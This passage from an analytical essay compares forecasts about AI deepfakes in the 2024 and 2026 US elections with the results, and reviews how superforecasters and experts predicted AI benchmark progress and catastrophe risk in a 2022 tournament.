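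Hwang was right about both elections, but as the title of that article suggests, he did not expect the calm to last. In a threat assessment for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he asked why a propagandist would bother with a deepfake when a crude fake sometimes works equally well. He also predicted that deepfakes tailored by technically sophisticated groups would become the greater threat over time. He was therefore skeptical about particular elections rather than the technology in general, which makes his record more useful than that of someone who dismissed every warning as hype.

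### What each group expected of 2024

By 2023 anyone could make a fake photograph or clone a voice with a consumer product, and about 2 billion people were due to vote in 2024.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that one of his greatest concerns was that AI models could manipulate and persuade people, including through disinformation in one-to-one conversations. He mentioned the coming election as a reason to worry. Altman gave no probability, and persuasion by a chatbot is a different danger from a fake video, so the number of deepfakes that appeared can't be used to judge his testimony.

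The companies' election policies also reflected concern. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, lists several. OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its services and blocked its tools from generating images of real people. Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, and TikTok began to label some AI-made content automatically. These rules turn away some customers, so the companies presumably thought the risk was real, but we can't tell from the rules how likely they thought serious harm was.

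The most prominent warning from experts came from the World Economic Forum, whose annual risk report draws on a survey of specialists in business, government and academia. In January 2024 the report called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was amplifying them. The ranking measured severity rather than probability, and it covered falsehoods from every source, so it could be correct in a year when almost all of them were made without AI.

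A Council on Foreign Relations commentary in early 2024 warned more specifically that a deepfake released just before Election Day could have an outsized effect because nobody would have time to debunk it. This describes a testable way that a deepfake might change a result, but again without a numerical estimate.

The skeptics explained their reasoning in the most detail. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". They examined the claims that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and personalize it.

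On quantity, they accepted that AI makes false content easier to produce, but argued that demand limits how much of it people consume. False stories are already plentiful online and usually free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply. If attention is limited and people already have all the misinformation they want, producing more of it should change little.

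On quality, they pointed out that Photoshop has long let people make convincing fakes. AI can also help journalists improve reliable news. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to boost misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it boosts reliable news before misinformation gained ground overall.

Simon and colleagues argued that AI makes personalized messages cheaper to write but not cheaper to deliver to the right person. Language models also have little information about individual users. Even well-targeted political messages have mostly had small effects, because persuading people is hard.

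They acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with strong news media, and that they could not rule out worse effects elsewhere.

When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023 for anyone to download, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that it would not cause a surge of misinformation. They argued that the hard part of an influence campaign is distributing the content, and that AI does not make distribution cheaper.

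The disagreement is about what limited deceivers before AI. AI should cause a surge in deception if the obstacle was the cost or difficulty of making fakes, but it should matter much less if the obstacle was finding people who would watch and believe them. The skeptics' argument about demand is strongest for material that people seek out or share with friends, and weaker for phone calls and television advertisements, which reach people who never asked for them. For those, the skeptics have to rely on the separate finding that political advertising persuades few people.

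### What the forecasting platforms said

Forecasting platforms put numbers on several related questions. The forecasts come from open crowds, not from panels of superforecasters.

In *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any of Meta's reports for 2023 on the covert influence campaigns it had removed would indicate that a campaign may have used a large language model. "May have" is a low bar, but the crowd's final forecast was 16%, and the answer was no. The answer would have been yes if the question had covered OpenAI's reports and had a slightly later deadline, since OpenAI described five such campaigns in May 2024.

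In Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), forecasters estimated the probability that Meta would report an AI-driven covert campaign to influence the 2024 US presidential election. ("Coordinated inauthentic behavior" is Meta's term for networks of fake accounts that work together.) The forecast was 73% at one point and 66% when the question closed on December 31, 2024. The question was still awaiting resolution after that, and its outcome is unconfirmed. It is hard to resolve partly because "AI-driven" is ambiguous. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told reporters in December 2024 that AI had not been "a particularly effective tool" for helping covert campaigns evade detection. This implies that some campaigns had used AI, but a campaign that used it only for a few profile pictures might not count as AI-driven.

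Manifold's play-money market *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* defined its subject more precisely. To count, a deepfake had to aim to influence the 2024 US presidential election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and be conclusively debunked but still widely believed, according to mainstream news media. The market stood at 26% at one point in 2024. Its resolution is also unconfirmed. The last condition is the hardest to judge, since a fake can reach millions of people without many of them believing it. A narrower Manifold market, *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt*, resolved no. It required one party, or an organization aligned with it, to use a fabricated recording as evidence of an opponent's wrongdoing.

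| Platform | Event | Last known forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Deepfake of a 2018 US candidate gets 2 million views | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Meta's 2023 reports mention possible use of a language model | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| Metaculus | Politician in a G20 country blames an election loss on a deepfake before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
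| Metaculus | Meta reports AI-driven interference in the 2024 US election | 66% | Unconfirmed | 0.12 if yes, 0.44 if no |
| Manifold | Major deepfake scandal in the 2024 US presidential race | 26% | Unconfirmed | 0.55 if yes, 0.07 if no |

The near-perfect score in the third row is misleading. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) opened in May 2023 and closed on the last day of 2024. By then its 187 forecasters had almost no time left in which they could be wrong, and 1% was an easy forecast to make. Metaculus also calculates a baseline score, which covers the crowd's forecasts over the whole life of a question. For a yes-or-no question, at any moment, it is

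Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability that the crowd gave to what turned out to be the right answer. Metaculus averages this over time. Higher is better: constant certainty in the right answer earns 100, and a constant 50% earns 0.

The crowd scored −51.7 on this question, which is worse than forecasting 50% throughout. The score is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so the crowd did as badly as someone who gave "no" about a 35% chance every day for 19 months. That constant forecast, 65% for "yes", would have a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.0001 for the crowd's last forecast.

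The 65% figure may not be the ordinary average of the crowd's forecasts, because a logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily. A crowd that forecast 88% for half of the period and 1% for the other half would also score about −51.7, although its average forecast would be only about 45%. In either case, the crowd must have given the event a high probability for a substantial part of the period. Individual forecasters did worse on average than the crowd, since the crowd's peer score, which compares its combined forecast with those of the participants, was positive at 29.6.

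By the same calculation, the 2018 question's baseline score of 63.2 corresponds to a constant forecast of about 23% for "yes", close to the final 20%. The 2018 crowd seems to have been fairly unworried throughout, while the 2023 crowd started out alarmed and lowered its forecast as the deadline approached.

The question required only that a politician blame a deepfake for an election defeat, and a losing politician can do that whether or not a deepfake exists. The 2023 crowd's early alarm therefore did not necessarily mean that forecasters expected deepfakes to decide elections. They may have overestimated how tempting the excuse would be.

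### How the 2024 elections went

The best-known deepfake of the American campaign was an automated phone call to New Hampshire voters in January 2024, in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Tuquero, a political consultant had a New Orleans street magician make the recording, which took 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant then faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A commenter on Manifold said the call reached up to 25,000 voters, a quarter of the number the market there required for a major scandal. Days after the call, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in automated calls.

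Nothing similar followed on a large scale. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that there was no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places, a danger close to the one the Council on Foreign Relations had described. He thought such misinformation was unlikely to have decided the presidential election. Most of the deepfakes in the database were satire. The next most common purpose was to damage someone's reputation, followed by entertainment.

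False claims were common in 2024, but they rarely depended on AI. Donald Trump and his running mate claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, and AI-made pictures then illustrated a story that was already spreading. A Russian network hired an actor for a staged video in which a woman accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run. In September, the US government office that tracks foreign influence operations said AI had not "revolutionized" them.

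Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners identified across major elections in the US, the UK, France, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Dawn quoted Clegg as saying, "The delta between what was expected and what appeared is quite significant." Meta develops AI models and had an interest in showing that its policies had worked. Its figure also covers only the posts that fact-checkers chose to examine and correctly recognized as AI-made. Still, even if the true share was several times higher, it would have been small.

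The concern that real evidence would become easier to deny has better support. Once people know that fakes exist, a politician can dismiss genuine footage as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend." Trump falsely said that AI had made a video of his gaffes and a photo of a crowd of Harris supporters. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Simon and colleagues had argued in advance that this tactic doesn't depend on AI, since Trump had questioned a real recording of himself years earlier. They were right that the tactic is old, but in 2024 politicians used AI as the excuse. These few examples don't show how often voters accepted it.

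### The study of 78 cases

After the elections, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They judged whether each item's maker meant to deceive and, for the deceptive ones, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

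Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In 22 cases candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning, and in 19 of those the aim was apparently to improve the campaign's material. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to read out typed messages. In Venezuela, journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government retaliation. The other 39 cases, including four financial scams, were meant to deceive. They estimated that imitating any of these 39 without AI, by hiring a photo editor, video editor or voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

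They also compared deepfakes with "cheap fakes", which are misleading images and videos made with ordinary editing, staging or a false caption. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organization, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content in its collection of misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. In one Indian cheap fake, someone cut the word "not" from a speech so that the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

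The American ratio means that AI-made items were about one in eight of the cheap fakes and AI-made items combined. That is much more than Meta's figure of under 1%, but Meta's total included false claims of every kind, many of them plain text. Calling either number "the AI share of misinformation" is therefore unclear without saying what it is a share of.

The 78 cases may be an undercount, because a database of known deepfakes leaves out those that fooled everybody, which are the ones that matter most. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that many entries might be missing, but noted that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries over a slightly longer period. In the American comparison, AI fakes would equal cheap fakes only if fact-checkers had missed six out of every seven deepfakes while catching every cheap fake. Fact-checkers can also count too many. One video in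 Wired's database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

The sample is also small. If the 78 cases were a random sample of all election deepfakes, the share without deceptive intent could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%. The real uncertainty is larger because journalists collected the cases that came to their attention. The two researchers were also grading their own prediction, using their own judgment of what counted as deceptive.

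Neither side can measure the effect of deepfakes by counting them. One deepfake that millions of people believe could do more harm than a hundred cheap fakes that nobody sees. AI can also influence an election without deceiving anyone. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accused of human rights abuses, campaigned with an AI-made cartoon version of himself that softened his image, and he won the presidency. Kapoor and Narayanan saw this as a continuation of older propaganda, since a cartoonist could have drawn the character cheaply. Classifying the cartoon as "not deceptive" does not show whether it won him votes.

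The cost estimate is the more persuasive half of the study. The fake Biden call cost $1, and a human impersonator might have cost a few hundred, so AI may have made the call hundreds of times cheaper. But a few hundred dollars would not have deterred a political consultant. The estimate is less reassuring about campaigns that need thousands of different fakes, because hiring an actor for each would be expensive.

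### Whether precautions kept the peace

Developers could reply that 2024 was quiet because people acted on their warnings. Tuquero reports that Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections. Schiff believed the bans, detection tools and public awareness campaigns had all mattered.

The precautions came before the danger period, and some could plausibly have stopped a deepfake, but the refusals were easy to get around. Reporters at PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, found that Meta's image generator readily made pictures that could have supported the story about Haitians and pets. Anyone refused by one tool could use another, or make a simple fake without AI, which no AI company could prevent. Since such simple fakes worked well, the refusals probably changed deceivers' methods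 more than how much they deceived people.

Legal penalties may have done more than chatbots' refusals to prevent election deepfakes. Regulators and prosecutors quickly identified the people behind the Biden call, and the prospect of a multimillion-dollar fine could discourage imitators. No one repeated the call on a similar scale, but one case is not enough to tell whether others were deterred or simply not interested.

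### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, campaigns were openly paying to show AI-made material to voters. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, has been counting ads that campaigns and other groups made or altered with AI. Its report *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported 220 by mid-October, with at least $137 million spent on them. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle.

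The last comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because it starts from a very small base. It implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 promoting AI-made ads in 2024. Other advertising in 2026 is a more helpful comparison. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising for Senate candidates at $463 million in the two weeks up to October 11. The $137 million spent on AI-made ads over the whole cycle up to mid-October was less than a third of that. AI-made ads had become a normal part of campaigning but were still a small part of the advertising that voters saw.

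More than 80% of the ads came from Republican campaigns or allied groups, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), and Deck gives 90% for the later total. Many used AI to put an opponent next to a divisive Democrat, such as Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Campaigns could do this with a photo editor before AI, so these ads fit Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI mostly replaces older methods.

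*How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI-made ads from a conservative nonprofit group that went further, skewing the words and positions of Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI material. Without a disclosure, viewers lose the easiest way to find out that an ad used AI. That doesn't prove the ad deceived anyone, since a campaign might use AI only to make a background image.

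The developers' safeguards were also weak at this point. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the chatbots' answers consistently countered election conspiracy theories. However, most of the chatbots could not detect AI-made images, sound or video, including their own, and some still produced images with false election claims on request. These results make it harder to credit refusals with preventing harm, at least in 2026.

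Experts had also begun to fear that voters would stop believing genuine material, not just that they would fall for fakes, according to Walker (2026) in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*.

There is still no good evidence on whether the ads changed votes. The published figures cover spending, sponsors and labels. Comparing election results in places with and without AI-made ads would not settle the question, because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race and nearly all of these ads favored Republicans. Any effect of AI would be mixed up with the effects of Republican advertising in general and the national mood. A useful experiment would show similar voters either an AI-made ad or a conventional ad with the same message, then compare their opinions. That would measure what AI adds, which is the point in dispute, but not how long the effect lasts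 or whether anyone votes differently.

### Volume, deception and votes

Whether the skeptics have been right depends on what they claimed. "AI misinformation is overblown" can mean that there won't be much of it, that it won't deceive people more than older methods do, or that it won't change how people vote.

| Version of the skeptics' claim | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| There will not be a flood of AI-made election material | Held | No longer safe: at least $187 million behind AI-made ads |
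| AI will add little deception beyond what cheap fakes achieve | Held in the cases that journalists and fact-checkers collected | Open |
| AI will not change how people vote | No sign of a decisive effect | Not measured |

Simon and colleagues expected that AI could increase the supply of misinformation but argued that the increase would matter little, so the volume of advertising in 2026 does not contradict them. The ads are harder to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that there would be no tidal wave. But that prediction concerned misinformation that people could make with a free language model, and many of the 2026 ads were neither written by such a model nor outright false. The people who were clearly wrong are those who took Hwang's 2018 suggestion literally and assumed that political deepfakes might never become significant.

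To assess deception, someone could repeat the 2024 study with the 220 ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list, sorting them by intent and estimating what each would have cost without AI. The results might well differ from those of 2024, because Wired's database included parodies, chatbot mistakes and journalists' experiments, while the 2026 list consists of paid ads aimed at voters, most of them attacks by one party on the other.

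The ads test the skeptics' explanation as well as their conclusion. If distribution is the bottleneck, AI should most benefit those who can already reach an audience. That is roughly what happened in 2026. The big spenders were established campaigns and political committees that could afford airtime, rather than anonymous individuals, and the $187 million was spent on promotion, not on making the fakes. The skeptics' theory was sound, but it was less reassuring than it seemed in 2023, because American campaigns have plenty of money for distribution.

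The skeptics' strongest evidence about votes is the long record of research finding that political advertising has small effects. This makes a large national swing due to deepfakes unlikely, but a small effect could still change the result of a close contest. If an ad moves three voters in every thousand from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by 0.6 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a race decided by half a point. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in an election result. A skeptic who says "AI has only small effects" and a developer who says "AI could swing an election" may therefore be describing an effect of the same size.

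Kapoor and Narayanan also considered whether better technology and more skilled operators would eventually make AI disinformation more effective, and answered, "We don't think so." That prediction remains open. Like OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, it has no deadline. This made the warning impossible to refute, and it makes their prediction impossible to prove, although one clear case in any future election could refute it.

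## The 2022 forecasting tournament on AI progress

Most of the election questions were about harm. A 2022 tournament is a better test of capability forecasts, because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions about how well AI would do on particular tests by particular dates. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

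There had already been a sign that this might happen. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests on June 30 of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the best system at the time got 6.9% right, and the forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022. That day, Google researchers published results for a model called Minerva, which got 50.3%.

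The crowd also forecast a top score of 57.1% on MMLU, the test of expert-level knowledge, but the best system reached 67.5%. AI did only slightly better than forecast at recognizing actions in videos, however, and worse than forecast at classifying images altered to fool it (66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%).

The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, so the crowd may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the team had given only about a 25% chance to a higher score in 2026.

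### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats to humanity. Its researchers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, and whether those who forecast the next few years well had distinctive views about the rest of the century.

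Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the last each team looked at what other teams had concluded. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than 5 million words. Everyone estimated the chances of several catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

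It is easy to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves in two years, but not when it resolves in 2100. For the distant questions, the tournament's organizers instead rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), bonuses went to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations. The organizers hoped that skill at predicting others' forecasts would be an early sign of reliability, though forecasters can agree with one another and still be wrong.

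Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

### The AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI's performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading comprehension test with long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Since all four outcomes happened, each Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and 1.

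| Outcome reached | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Brier, superforecasters | Brier, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The experts did better on every question, but someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25 and beaten both groups easily.

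That comparison is too harsh, however, because it treats the forecasts as yes-or-no, when participants gave a range of possible scores for each test and a range of years for the Olympiad. The percentages are best read as the chance each group gave to a result at least as high, or as early, as the real one. Scoring them as yes-or-no forecasts sets the threshold at the actual result, so the answer is always yes. This method never penalizes an overestimate, so anyone who had predicted perfect marks on every test would have scored 0.

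It also changes what counts as a good score. For a calibrated forecaster, results should fall evenly across the predicted range, sometimes near the top and sometimes near the bottom. The probability p in the table would then be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the average Brier score would be

∫₀¹ (1 − p)² dp = 1/3

So the proper benchmark for the superforecasters' 0.82 and the experts' 0.58 is about 0.33.

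The size of the miss disappears too. Suppose an AI system scores 85% on a test. One forecaster had expected about 80% and another about 40%, but both gave a 10% chance to 85% or more. Both get a Brier score of 0.81, although the first was much closer. A rule called the continuous ranked probability score avoids this by applying the Brier score at every possible threshold and adding up the results:

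CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a score of x or less, y is the actual score, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A lower result means a better forecast, and overestimates count against the forecaster as much as underestimates. Calculating it requires the whole forecast range, so a single percentage is not enough.

Even so, the four percentages can be used to test whether bad luck could explain the misses. If the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in 1,000 tries, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. But the results were not independent, since all of them depended on better language models. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances are somewhere in between,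 though this calculation also simplifies by treating a group's average as one person's forecast. Bad luck could plausibly explain the experts' misses, but it is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters'.

### Why the experts did better on AI

Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the two groups before the 2024 results were known. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva had reached 50.3% around the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thought many superforecasters had missed this result, perhaps because they ran out of time, and that some experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts but stayed below the experts, whose median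 for 2024 was 80%.

He had previously suspected that AI researchers were worse than professional forecasters at predicting AI progress. In 2021, he had found the Hypermind crowd's predictions for MATH surprisingly bold, but progress exceeded them. One reason he gave for the reversal is that his earlier impression of experts came from hallway conversations, while in the tournament they had to write down probabilities and could earn some money for being right. AI experts' casual remarks may therefore be a poor guide to their considered forecasts.

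The groups also differed on how much the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost, with a median forecast of $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had probably cost around $60 million or more to train. Participants who gave low figures argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting their spending. The experts had started much higher and came down after discussion, so persuasion seems to have moved them in the wrong direction on this question.

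Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled that many of his colleagues saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Their comparison was reasonable, since AI researchers had promised too much for decades, but it failed because the field had changed faster than people's opinion of it. Forecasters later adjusted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results.

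### Good overall, poor on AI

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

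On average, individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the recent trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit both rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but the medians did not beat the trend rule.

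Extending a trend in AI test scores also takes some judgment. The best MATH score rose by about 43 points in the year to June 2022. Another rise that large would have taken it to about 94% by June 2023, but it rose by 19 points, to just under 70%.

The questions on climate technology help explain how the superforecasters could do so badly on AI and still match the experts overall. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

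In both fields, superforecasters expected slower technological change than experts did, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. The experts may have done better on AI because they understood the technology better. Or people who work on a technology may generally expect it to advance quickly, and AI happened to be the field that did. Four AI questions and two climate questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

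On the four AI outcomes, the experts led by about 0.24 Brier points per question. In an average across all the questions, the superforecasters would have tied with them by doing just 0.03 points better on each of the other 34. This calculation is only an illustration, because the institute scored the full tournament differently. The overall tie is therefore weak evidence about whom to trust on AI. The four AI results are more relevant, but they are few and closely connected.

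### Estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100

The organizers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. They counted as extinction any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. In the table, the experts' figures for AI come from AI specialists, and those for all causes come from experts in every field.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
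|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year before 2100 | 2–3% | 25% |
| Year advanced AI arrives | 2060 | 2046 |

Both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record. The experts were therefore not more pessimistic about every risk.

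Estimates of very small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities and were probably less affected, but nobody has shown by how much. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The gap between superforecasters and experts is more informative than either group's exact estimate.

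Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially moved the other in months of argument, despite incentives to persuade. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Scoring those people's short-run forecasts therefore tests little of what makes their view distinctive.

### Whether short-run accuracy says whom to trust on catastrophe

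The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently give high or low estimates of risk, so the tournament does not support the argument that whichever group forecasts better should be believed about catastrophe.

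This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which pushes any correlation toward zero, and only some of the questions were about AI. But the tournament found no link between accuracy and forecasts of AI risk, so it doesn't support the claim that good forecasters have shown the risk to be low, or that the experts' better AI scores have shown it to be high. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find.

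The AI results do bear on one part of the disagreement. Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the experts did, and if they were too slow on MATH and the Olympiad, they may be too slow about that as well. The organizers' survey after the tournament shows how much this would matter. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor fully, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered went from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction to 1%. The AI experts, of whom only about 20 replied, went from 2% to 6%. (The second question covered extinction from any cause, so the two are not perfectly comparable.)

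Superforecasters who accepted the experts' view of AI's pace would thus raise their estimates about fourfold and still be well below the experts. Most of the remaining dispute is about whether governments would restrict such systems once they exist, whether companies would deploy them anyway, and whether people could keep them under control. Predicting how governments and armies would respond to a dangerous machine takes political judgment, which superforecasters originally proved they had, as well as the knowledge of AI needed to predict a test score.

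A follow-up project found that evidence from the near future is unlikely to settle the disagreement. The institute brought together 22 people, one group that put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at about 25% and another that put it at about 0.1%. It asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on this, but the answer to the best question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Both groups expected powerful AI, giving a roughly 90% chance that it would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% in the first group and 30% in the second.

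Waiting until 2100 might not settle the disagreement either. If AI has caused no catastrophe by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 98% and the experts 88%, which favors the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the experts by 6 to 1.

The next set of questions resolves in 2030 and should provide more useful evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

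### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risks, so their 3% estimate for extinction may not reflect the views of AI researchers in general. This matters less for the benchmark forecasts, which have since been checked against actual results.

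The tournament can't show how well developers or public skeptics of AI progress forecast, because few participants spoke for either group. Some experts worked in industry, but they forecast as individuals, mostly under anonymous usernames, and the published results do not separate them from academics. Some superforecasters shared the skeptics' doubts, but their scores don't show what well-known skeptics would have predicted. One participant did have inside information. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, this person reported declining to answer the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

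## Forecasts from 2024 to 2026 of how fast AI would improve

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed. People who forecast AI progress from late 2024 on had two more years of evidence and could correct for the earlier mistake. Their record matters because most danger warnings combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a guess about how people will use it. If a developer warns that AI will soon run cyberattacks by itself, and no model can until 2040, the warning is wrong about the next decade even if it is right about what hackers want. If the capability arrives earlier than forecast, defenders have less time to prepare than they thought.

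### The AI Digest survey

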